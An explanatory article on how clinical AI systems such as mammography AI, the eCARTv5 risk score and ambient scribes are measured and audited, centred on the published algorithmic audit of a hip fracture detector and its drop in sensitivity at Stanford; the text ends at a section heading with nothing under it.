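# Algorithmic audits of clinical AI: how failures are found and who answers for them

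## How clinical AI systems work and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical AI system is software built on a machine-learning model whose output clinicians use to diagnose, treat or manage patients. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to many past cases so that it can produce an output for a new one, such as a probability, a mark on an image or a paragraph of text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. A medical algorithmic audit is a structured investigation of how and why a clinical AI system can fail, what the consequences would be, and how to respond. Auditors use the ordinary measures of accuracy, so this section explains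 those measures and the systems they apply to.

### Three kinds of system

Breast screening offers a well-documented example of AI that reads medical images. In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, reported in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a commercial AI system first scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists.

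eCARTv5 is a risk score computed from the patient record. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it to estimate the chance that a patient on an ordinary hospital ward will die there or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. It has 97 inputs, among them age, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day and nurses' assessments. The model itself is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct what the earlier ones got wrong.

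Language models, which produce text, now draft many clinical notes. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial of two such products, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, among 238 physicians in 14 specialties. Other language-model systems draft advice for clinicians or patients.

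### From a measurement to an action

When a nurse on a medical ward records a patient's breathing rate as 28 breaths a minute, the entry in the electronic record triggers a new eCARTv5 calculation. The patient's highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours carries more weight in this calculation than any other input. If an input has no new value, the software uses the last recorded one. It then converts the model's probability into a score from 0 to 100.

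A threshold is the score above which a system calls a case positive or raises an alert. Churpek and colleagues tested two thresholds, 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. A score of 94 would trigger an alert at a hospital that uses the 93 threshold, but not at one that alerts only at 97.

An alert can help a patient only if staff act on it and it comes while something can still be done. CHARTWatch, a similar system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, sends alerts so that doctors and nurses can step in early, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that nurses there also used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to divide patients among themselves.

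The developer builds the system and states its intended use, meaning the task, patients, setting and users it is for. The deployer is the hospital or other provider that puts it into use. One organisation can be both, as when St. Michael's developed CHARTWatch for its own wards. Clinicians read the output and decide what to do. Their decisions affect patients, who often don't notice that software was involved. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says there is no noticeable difference for the woman being screened.

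Regulators decide whether a developer may sell a system as a medical device. The FDA cleared eCART based on the study by Churpek and colleagues. Some widely used software never goes through this review. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that none of the 27 AI scribes in use in England in the summer of 2026 was regulated as a medical device.

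### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers measure a system's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference label, which is a record of what was true of each patient. This label is seldom perfect. For eCARTv5, the label came from hospital records of deaths and transfers, and Churpek and colleagues could not tell unexpected transfers to intensive care from expected ones. In MASAI, cancers missed at screening were found only if a doctor diagnosed them later, so the researchers needed two years of follow-up.

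Once patients are labelled, an evaluator can sort them into the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a real example using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women and counted a probability of 10% or more as positive.

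| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| ADNEX at 10% or more | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| ADNEX below 10% | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (414 of 578, or 72%). A doctor looking at an alert needs the PPV, because the doctor knows that the patient was flagged but not whether the patient has the condition.

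PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. This example applies a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 160 | 1,600 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 980 | 800 |
| All flagged patients | 1,140 | 2,400 |
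| PPV | 14% | 67% |

In general, writing *p* for the share of patients who have the disease,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The software is identical in both columns. In the first, six alerts in seven are false, and in the second it is one in three. A system that works well in a specialist clinic full of sick people can therefore bury a general ward in false alarms. (In practice sensitivity and specificity tend to move too, since the patients in the two places differ in more than the rate of disease.)

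The four cells are harder to apply to a scribe's note, which holds dozens of statements and has no fixed list of what it ought to contain. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the resulting notes against the transcripts. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. On a sample of the suspected errors, the checking model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with nothing else changed. An error rate for generated text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strict the check was.

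### Thresholds, AUC and calibration

Choosing a threshold is a medical decision. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% threshold for ADNEX means surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. When asked, clinicians from different countries named thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Raising the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97 increases PPV from 9.0% to 14.2%, but it lowers sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6% and shortens the median warning before a patient deteriorates from 16 hours to 5. These percentages are calculated per score, not per patient, and the typical admission produced 46 scores. A PPV of 9.0% therefore means that about nine in every hundred scores of 93 or more were followed by a deterioration within a day.

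The model's AUC is 0.834 whichever of the two thresholds is used. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how a system performs at the threshold a hospital has chosen. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with the ADNEX model. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the women would remain in the same order. But no woman's estimate could then exceed 1%, so at the 10% threshold the model would recommend advanced surgery for nobody and its sensitivity would be zero.

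The division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the disease. ADNEX's probabilities were somewhat too low even before the division. The 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of those probabilities. eCARTv5's predictions were close to the observed rates at low scores but too low at high ones. Such errors matter most near a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, for example, a woman with a true risk of 12% and an estimate of 9% falls below it when she should be above it. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to report calibration and AUC, together with a measure such as net benefit, which weighs missed cases against false alarms.

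### From training data to a clinical trial

How much an accuracy figure shows depends on which patients the model was tested on. Developers first fit a model to training data, and it can do very well on those cases just by learning their peculiarities. Internal testing therefore uses other patients from the same population, such as those whose records the developers held back. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period not represented in the training data.

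eCARTv5 went some way along this road. Its training data covered 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois. The external validation covered 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states, and there the AUC of 0.834 is an average over three health systems whose own figures ran from 0.807 to 0.872. In the lowest of the three, the published table even puts an older version of eCART slightly ahead, at 0.812, which is hard to square with the text's statement that eCARTv5 came first in every hospital.

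Churpek and colleagues then ran the model on live data from 205,946 further admissions, and its AUC was 0.828. For most of these admissions, they also recalculated the scores later from stored records, and the AUC was slightly higher than it had been live (0.825 against 0.817). One likely reason is that staff correct and backdate entries, so stored records are tidier than the data the software had at the time.

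None of this shows that patients do better, as Churpek and colleagues caution. Showing that requires a study that compares patient outcomes with and without staff using the system. Unity Health Toronto reported 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after CHARTWatch went live. The study compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after the launch, and used 8,470 admissions to wards without alerts as a check. It did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the wards or periods could explain part of the fall.

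The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Lund University presents this as 12% fewer missed cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial firmly supports only the conclusion it was designed to test, that AI-supported reading is not more than 20% worse on this measure. The trial tested radiologists and software working together, so it doesn't show how accurate the software is alone.

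The scribe trial mainly measured time. Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. To assess accuracy, the trial relied on questionnaires, in which physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that these were most often omissions or wrong pronouns. "Occasionally" is hard to compare with the result from Fox and colleagues, who checked notes against transcripts and found errors in one note in three.

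### Errors unlike a clinician's

A clinician and an AI system with the same sensitivity can miss different patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) attributes 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception. The finding is faint, or the reader does not search the whole image, or spots one abnormality and stops looking for a second. Software processes the whole image every time and does not tire. Its errors come chiefly from relying on patterns that held in the training data but do not hold in the new patient. The paper cites a skin cancer model that may respond to the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles.

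*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, using CT scans as the reference label, and found that the two made partly different errors. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, radiologists missed more of the 197 hip fractures than the software did, but only two fractures were missed by both.

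This is often a good reason to use both readers, but combining their findings also combines their false alarms. When Damar and Yaman pooled the two sets of findings, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Replacing one reader with the other is also risky because, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* observes, a system with higher sensitivity may still miss cases a doctor would have found. If software misses 5 patients in 100 and a doctor misses 15, the doctor might have caught all 5 that the software missed.

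Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. A doctor checking a colleague's note would have little reason to look for this kind of error.

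Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output. They also count correct outputs reached by a clearly flawed route, because a model that relies on ink marks to get the right answer will eventually be used on a patient who has none. A failure mode is a tendency to make the same kind of error under certain conditions. For example, a single garbled drug name in a note is an error, while an AI scribe that repeatedly adds examination findings to notes of telephone calls has a failure mode. A hospital that knows about this failure mode can warn its doctors or stop using the scribe for telephone calls.

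Accuracy figures do not reveal failure modes, because they count errors without showing what the errors have in common or what harm they would do. Liu and colleagues describe the audit as a change of aim, from the best performance a system can achieve to "the worst mistake it could make". In the example with 2% disease, the system missed 40 of 200 sick patients. Its sensitivity is 80% whether those 40 are a random scattering of mild cases, the patients who will die without treatment that night, or patients who were all scanned on the same machine. An auditor reads the 40 records to look for such patterns and judge how serious the errors are.

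## The stages of an audit, shown on a hip fracture detector

Auditors read the records of misjudged patients fairly late in an audit. First they settle what the system is for, list the ways it could hurt someone and obtain the data. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed the usual order of work in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for technology companies that want to check their own products before launch. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Liu and colleagues adapted the method for medicine two years later. One of them, the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, tried the adapted method on software that looks for broken hips on X-rays from an emergency department in Adelaide, Australia. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) published the results and the audit's working documents in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection*.

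### From technology companies to hospitals

Outside investigators usually test a product after its release, and they see only its outputs, because companies guard their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues wanted employees to audit products too, with full access and while the company could still cancel the product. Their audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents with assigned authors. For example, auditors write the social impact assessment, engineers describe the model and its training data, and both groups write the repair plan. Much of this paperwork is modeled on the design history file, where medical device makers must record how they designed a product and which risks they considered.

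Auditors judge the product against the company's own published principles. Raji and colleagues work through two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and its audit might end with advice to train on more varied faces and to ask for consent on the screen. The other is a tool for predicting child abuse. A false alarm can split up a family and a missed case can leave a child to die, so the audit may well end in cancellation. Raji and colleagues concede that it is a weakness for auditors to work for the company they are auditing, and they want internal audits to be only one of several checks.

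Liu and colleagues keep the five stages but replace company principles with patient safety and the fair distribution of care. They also allow hospitals to audit systems that they use but cannot change.

| Stage | Work | Main documents | What usually only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the system is for and what it should improve | Statements of intended use and intended impact | Set the intended use |
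| Mapping | Trace the data and the patient's path, then list and rank possible failures | Failure analysis with a priority number for each risk | Draw on unpublished evidence and knowledge of the training data |
| Artifact collection | Gather data, past evaluations and access to the model | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model | Describe the training data |
| Testing | Read errors, compare patient groups, try to provoke failures | Test results | Test with the model's inner workings in view |
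| Reflection | Weigh the risks and decide what to do | Summary report with a plan of action | Retrain the model, or change its threshold or intended use |

The hospital has its own advantages, because its staff know what happens to a patient before and after the software runs and hold the data from everyday use. Liu and colleagues therefore want the two sides to audit together where they can.

In Adelaide, members of the research team had built the detector, and one of them, Oakden-Rayner, carried out the audit. It was an internal audit, as Raji and colleagues use the term, of a detector that no hospital had yet put into use.

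### Scoping

The first documents describe the system's intended use and its intended impact, which is the improvement in care it is supposed to bring. The first X-ray is inconclusive for up to one in ten patients with a suspected hip fracture. These patients have further scans, but only about a third turn out to have a fracture. The detector's intended use is to find fractures on the first X-ray, so that staff can admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and book more imaging if necessary. The intended impacts are faster admission and surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and, eventually, healthier patients.

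A developer can only guess at the detector's impact, since that depends on the hospital. One hospital might buy it to shorten waiting times and another to save on scans, so they would judge it by different measures.

Scoping also identifies the cases the system should not be used on. The Adelaide detector cannot judge hips that contain metal from earlier surgery, so other software removes those images first. It removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hip images in the Royal Adelaide Hospital's collection, or 27%. A hospital that read only the accuracy figures could easily overlook that they leave out these hips.

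Finally, the auditor lists any outcomes so serious that they must never happen. Hospitals already keep such lists for ordinary care, and the standard example is surgery on the wrong limb.

### Mapping and the risk priority number

In the mapping stage, auditors trace the data from the X-ray machine, through the software that crops out each hip, to the detector's score. They also trace the patient's care by establishing who sees the score, what that person does next, and which existing checks might catch a mistake.

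Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) turns these maps into a list of risks. Engineers in aerospace, chemical plants and medical device companies use it to look for failures before they happen, asking how each step of a process could go wrong, what the effect would be and how likely that is. In a hypothetical entry for the hip detector, the software that removes images with metal might miss a small screw. The detector would then score a kind of hip that was absent from its training data, and a doctor who trusted the score might send a patient home with a fracture. Liu and colleagues warn that FMEA is neither complete nor easy to reproduce. They value it because it makes people think about possible failures, and don't treat it as a pass-or-fail test.

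The list soon grows too long to test everything on it, so auditors rank the entries with a risk priority number. Engineers conventionally calculate it by multiplying three scores:

$$\text{risk priority number} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

The detection score is higher when staff are less likely to notice the failure before it does harm. In the hip audit, severity and occurrence scores each ranged from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust, while 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant the failure happened several times a day, while 1 meant at most once in six months.

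The audit left detection out of its risk scores. Staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures on the list, so nearly every entry would have received the same detection score, and a factor that is the same for every risk doesn't change their order. But the report should state this reason prominently, because it means that staff had little chance of catching the software's errors before they affected patients.

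One objection to this procedure is that it multiplies the scores as if they were quantities, when they are only ranks. A failure that could kill someone but happens at most twice a year scores 4 × 1 = 4. A much milder failure that happens somewhat more often scores the same, 2 × 2 = 4, though nothing about the two makes them equally important. The occurrence scale also understates differences in frequency. A failure that happens several times a day is about 500 times as frequent as one that happens once in six months, but its occurrence score is only four times as high.

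Liu and colleagues reply that the number only ranks the risks, so that auditors know where to start and can compare the next audit with this one. They say it doesn't measure safety and that nobody should set a cut-off for acceptable risk, so a score of 4 shouldn't be read as "safe". But multiplication distorts the ranking. The possibly fatal failure, at 4, ranks below a mild one that scores 2 × 3 = 6. An auditor can avoid this by looking at every risk of severity 4 first, whatever its product. The list of things that must never happen, drawn up during scoping, partly serves this purpose.

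### Collecting the evidence

"Artifacts" are the documents and materials the auditor needs before testing. They include the statements and risk list from earlier stages, the data, results of past evaluations and some form of access to the model.

Liu and colleagues give the training data low priority because a model's errors on the cases it learned from are a poor guide to its future errors. A datasheet is usually more useful. It describes how the data were collected and labelled and which patients they cover, so it can help identify groups that were scarce in training. Developers can also share it without giving away the valuable data.

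Data from everyday use come from the right patients but often lack reference labels. Without them, the auditor has to rely on weaker evidence, such as incident reports and user complaints, and should say so in the report.

In a white-box audit, the auditor can inspect the model's code and its parameters, the numbers fitted during training. In a black-box audit, the auditor submits cases and receives outputs, usually through a web page or a programming interface. Companies seldom allow white-box audits because they want to protect their intellectual property. Liu and colleagues think black-box audits provide most of the benefit, and they want developers to offer them to the hospitals that use their systems. Oakden-Rayner had the model, the test images, design documents for each component and reports of earlier tests.

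### Testing against radiologists

The detector is a neural network with 172 layers. Its developers trained it on 45,786 images of single hips, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. For the main test, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues chose 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from emergency patients whose images were not used in training. Thirteen doctors read the same 400 images. The main comparison was between the detector and five radiologists who used the high-quality monitors that their professional college requires for diagnosis.

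The detector's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. Radiologists give a yes-or-no answer rather than a score like the software's, so the researchers plotted each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity as a single point and fitted a curve to the five points. They borrowed this technique from studies that pool many trials of a diagnostic test, because simply averaging the radiologists' results makes them look worse than they are.

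The size of the gap depends on which of the radiologists' answers count as positive. They could choose "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two answers in between that asked for further imaging. The researchers counted only "definitely fracture" as positive, because the software is meant to spare patients further imaging. When they also counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval (0.958 to 1.000) that includes the detector's AUC. So the detector was better at settling cases without another scan, but it is much less certain that it was better at suspecting a fracture in the first place.

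An emergency department may care more about how the detector compares with doctors who are not radiologists, because its doctors often start treatment before a radiologist's report arrives. The five readers who were not radiologists had an AUC of only 0.902.

To turn scores into answers, the researchers fixed a threshold of 0.62. Oakden-Rayner (2022), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier draft of the paper, explains the choice. On the development images, 0.62 was the score at which the detector matched the best human sensitivity, about 95%. In the main test it gave a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, which works out at nine missed fractures and one false alarm. (The published text has "nine false negatives and one false negative", a misprint. A specificity of 99.5% on 200 unbroken hips means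 one false positive.)

### The threshold fails at Stanford

The researchers next ran the unchanged detector on 81 hip images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 with a fracture and 41 without. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the AUC in Adelaide. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector worked well at a new hospital.

| Images and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
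|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At a threshold of 0.62, the detector found 30 of the 40 Stanford fractures, a result Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call clinically unusable. Because there were only 40 fractures, the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 59% to 87%. It doesn't overlap with the thesis's interval for Adelaide, 91.8% to 97.9%, so the fall in sensitivity is real, but it could be anything from about 9 to 36 percentage points.

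To get the sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001. At Stanford, this raised the number of false alarms from none to five in 41 unbroken hips, a specificity of 87.8%. In an emergency department like Adelaide's, where 14% of the hips have a fracture, that specificity would give a PPV of about 57%, compared with about 94% for the detector in Adelaide at its original threshold. The researchers also chose the new threshold using the same 81 images they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

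In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner admits to having no reasonable explanation for the shift, and suggests that a model which keeps its AUC in a new population should also keep roughly the same sensitivity at a given threshold. The ADNEX example in the previous section shows that this expectation is mistaken. The published paper omits the admission. At Stanford, the fractures still scored higher than the unbroken hips, so the AUC held up, but many of them scored far lower than Adelaide's fractures had, and nobody has explained why.

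### Reading the ten errors

The steps so far are ordinary testing, though more thorough than most. The audit itself begins with comparisons between groups of patients and types of fracture. Before looking at the results, Oakden-Rayner sorted the fractures by location and by how far the broken ends had moved apart. The researchers calculated an AUC for each group and found nothing alarming. The detector did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. On the nine subtlest fractures, the radiologists did better, with an AUC of 0.982 compared with the detector's 0.964. The researchers had no records of race or ethnicity, so they could not compare results across those groups.

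Oakden-Rayner then looked at the ten errors one by one and saw that several of the hips had misshapen bones. To check for a pattern, the team reviewed all 400 images and found six with severe deformities of the femoral head or signs of Paget's disease, a disorder that disrupts the structure of bone. The detector got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Pictures in the paper by Liu and colleagues, together with the published counts, show that the three errors were two missed fractures and the only false alarm in the test.

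The detector also missed an obvious fracture, with the ends of the bone far apart, that a radiologist would be unlikely to miss. To find out why, Oakden-Rayner used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The detector seemed to rely on the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line. Radiologists use this line too, since a break in it suggests a fracture. In the missed case, the displaced pieces lined up into something like an intact curve. That would explain the error, but saliency maps are unreliable and this was a single case, so the researchers offer it only as a possibility.

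The group comparisons could not have revealed this miss. The table gives an AUC of 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, and the missed fracture must belong to one of these groups. One badly ranked case among 56 or 74 lowers the AUC so little that it still rounds to 1.000.

In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says that these risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair for the misshapen bones and the obvious fracture, but ordinary external validation revealed the problem at Stanford, and only because the researchers reported sensitivity at the fixed threshold as well as AUC.

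### How much six patients can prove

Three errors in six cases is weak evidence for a 50% error rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it is irrelevant because they were looking for possible sources of harm, not trying to show a statistically robust effect.

Misshapen bones very probably do cause trouble for this detector. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 images, a particular group of six would contain three or more of them about once in 4,600 tries. This figure overstates the case, because the radiologist noticed the group by looking at the errors and might have noticed some other pattern instead. But even with a hundred equally small groups to choose from, chance would produce one this bad only about 2% of the time. The detector's error rate on such hips is still unknown,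 and a hospital would need to know it before deciding what to do. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 such hips.

The researchers could have started on this with data they already had. The 400 images came from a larger set of 4,577 on which they had also run the detector, with a reference label for every hip. Its sensitivity there was 94.5% and its specificity 99.1%, which implies some 60 to 70 errors in all. The number of fractures in the set is 640 in the paper's text but 356 in its table, so the exact number of errors is uncertain. The paper describes a search for patterns in only ten of them. Liu and colleagues themselves advise auditors to confirm a suspicious group in a larger sample.

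A second reader would also have helped, since another radiologist might have seen a different pattern in the same ten images. Oakden-Rayner helped to build the detector, defined the fracture groups, judged the errors and co-wrote the audit method. The paper reports the detector's failures, so Oakden-Rayner evidently didn't use these roles to hide them.

The hip audit also gives a rough idea of how much white-box access adds. An outsider who could submit images and read the scores would have found the fall in sensitivity at Stanford, the errors on misshapen bones and the missed obvious fracture. Only the saliency maps required access to the model's inner workings, and they led only to a guess. In this case, at least, Liu and colleagues were right that black-box access provides most of the benefit, but that depends on seeing the scores. If the software returns only "fracture" or "no fracture",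 a hospital in Stanford's position can see that the software misses a quarter of its fractures, but not that a different threshold would find most of them.

### Reflection: deciding what to do

In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the system's intended use and impact, and recommend what should happen to it. The options depend on who decides.

A developer can retrain the hip detector by adding more misshapen hips to the training data, giving the existing ones more weight, or generating artificial ones. Retraining takes time, and a substantial change may require another regulatory review. Moving the threshold is quicker and is the obvious response to the Stanford result, but every site would need its own labelled images to find the right value. It would not necessarily help with misshapen bones, where the detector both missed fractures and raised false alarms, because lowering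 the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

A hospital can restrict the system's use. Liu and colleagues report that the hip audit recommended further monitoring of false positives in patients with deformed femurs, and excluding such patients from the intended use if the false positives proved to be a real failure mode. The emphasis on false positives is odd, because two of the three errors in that group were missed fractures, and a delayed diagnosis can be fatal. Exclusion also works only if somebody, such as the technician who takes the X-ray, can recognise these patients before the software runs. If the software works well, excluding them may also leave them with worse care than everyone else.

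A milder step is to add human review, with a radiologist checking either every result or only those for groups in which the detector is known to be weak. This makes sense when a reviewer can easily spot the error, as with the obvious fracture, or when the error would do little harm. It helps less with errors that the reviewer would also make.

The hospital can also withdraw the system altogether. Staff may have come to depend on the software, so Liu and colleagues want the harm from a sudden withdrawal weighed against the harm from continuing to use it.

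People find such decisions hard when a system is already popular or expensive. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest setting a hard stop in advance, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital stops using the system at once. If Stanford had adopted the detector with a hard stop at 90% sensitivity, finding only 30 of 40 fractures would have triggered it. Even the top of the confidence interval, 87%, is below that limit, so nobody could have blamed the result on the small sample. The people setting a hard stop also need to agree on how many cases they will count and how they will obtain the reference labels, or they will end up arguing about those instead.

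The audit ends with a summary report that contains the risk list, the test results, the decisions and a date for the next audit. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors to the regulator even when someone caught them in time, since another hospital using the same system may have no one to catch them.

### Audits since 2022

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2021 and reported that they knew of no earlier audit of a medical AI system. Whether there was one depends on the definition of an audit, since their reference list includes a 2020 article by Mahajan and colleagues on working with vendors to audit radiology software. In that approach, a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours reading every case the AI got wrong, much as Oakden-Rayner did alone.

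The word "audit" is still used loosely. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* and warned that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has passed an audit, because audits have no widely used standards.

More recent work has mostly widened what an audit covers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. It describes three places where such a system can fail even though the model works. Faulty formatting can corrupt a patient's record on its way into the model. Doctors can use the output in ways nobody planned. And one AI system can feed another, as when a language model summarises a patient's record and a second model calculates a risk from the summary.

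Several of the publications they discuss change the method accordingly:

- Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) connect the audit to continuous monitoring, so that certification doesn't rest on a single inspection.
- Mökander and Floridi (2023) report an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where dependence on outside suppliers limited what the auditors could examine.
- Mökander and colleagues (2025) divide the audit of a generative AI system into three: one for the company's governance, one for the model and one for each application built on it.
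- DeGrave and colleagues (2025) combine generative AI with physicians' expertise to study how melanoma classifiers reach their answers.

Davis and colleagues object that the melanoma audit measures only the model, but its results are presented as findings about the system. The same objection applies to much of the Adelaide audit. Oakden-Rayner mapped the path of an emergency patient, but all the tests used stored images. No doctor saw the detector's score while making a decision, so the audit could not show how often a doctor would overrule a correct score or accept a wrong one.

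It is hard to tell how often full medical audits are published. The closest available count comes from the review by Davis and colleagues. Of its 58 publications, 38 propose a way of auditing and only about 20 apply an existing one. Health care is the most common field, also with 20 publications, but the review doesn't show how many of those are applications. It leaves out audits confined to a model, and its searches ended in November 2024, so the true number of medical audits could be considerably higher. The review does show that the published audits have little in common. They follow more than 28 different approaches, fewer than 5% refer to an established standard, and more than half don't specify who the auditor is.

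## Testing a model in hospitals it was not trained on

The hip detector's test at Stanford was a small external validation. Many other models have gone through such tests. Most did somewhat worse than their developers had reported, and a few were hardly better than guessing.

### The steps of an external validation

Evaluators first freeze the model and its threshold, because adjusting either to suit the test patients would overstate the system's performance, as the lowered threshold at Stanford probably did. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared commercial programs that screen for diabetic eye disease. Each company sent a workstation with its software locked, and the researchers ran the programs offline.

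The evaluators should then choose patients who resemble those the hospital would use the system on. The safest choice is to include everyone who had the examination during a set period. Many studies exclude blurred images or patients with a second disease, which makes the test easier than clinical use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also cites a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The Stanford test had 40 fractures, fewer than this rule requires.

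Evaluators choose how to determine each patient's correct diagnosis before anyone sees the system's output. Lee and colleagues asked three eye doctors to grade a subset of the photographs independently, without seeing the hospital's original grades. A retina specialist then resolved their disagreements.

The evaluators then run the model and calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV, AUC and calibration. If the results are worse than the developer's, they look for the cause by comparing the patients, equipment and labels with those behind the training data. This comparison is hard when developers keep their training data secret. Lee and colleagues could only suggest reasons for the differences they found, because most of the companies had not published how they trained their programs.

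### Later patients, other hospitals and other kinds of care

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients, often at the original hospital. This is a fairly easy test because the scanners, record forms and most of the staff may be the same. Geographic validation tests the model at another hospital, where all of these can differ. A model can also be tested in another kind of care. For example, a model developed on hospital wards can be tested on outpatients.

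The software company Epic offers hospitals a model that estimates which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected the independent tests of this and other Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. At three Duke University hospitals, the readmission model had AUCs of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 among ordinary inpatients. Among 467 Duke patients receiving antibiotic infusions as outpatients, its AUC was 0.51, about the same as chance. A hospital that has validated a model on its inpatients therefore needs to test it again before using it for a different group of patients.

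### Five kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Knowing the kind of shift helps an evaluator predict which performance measures will worsen.

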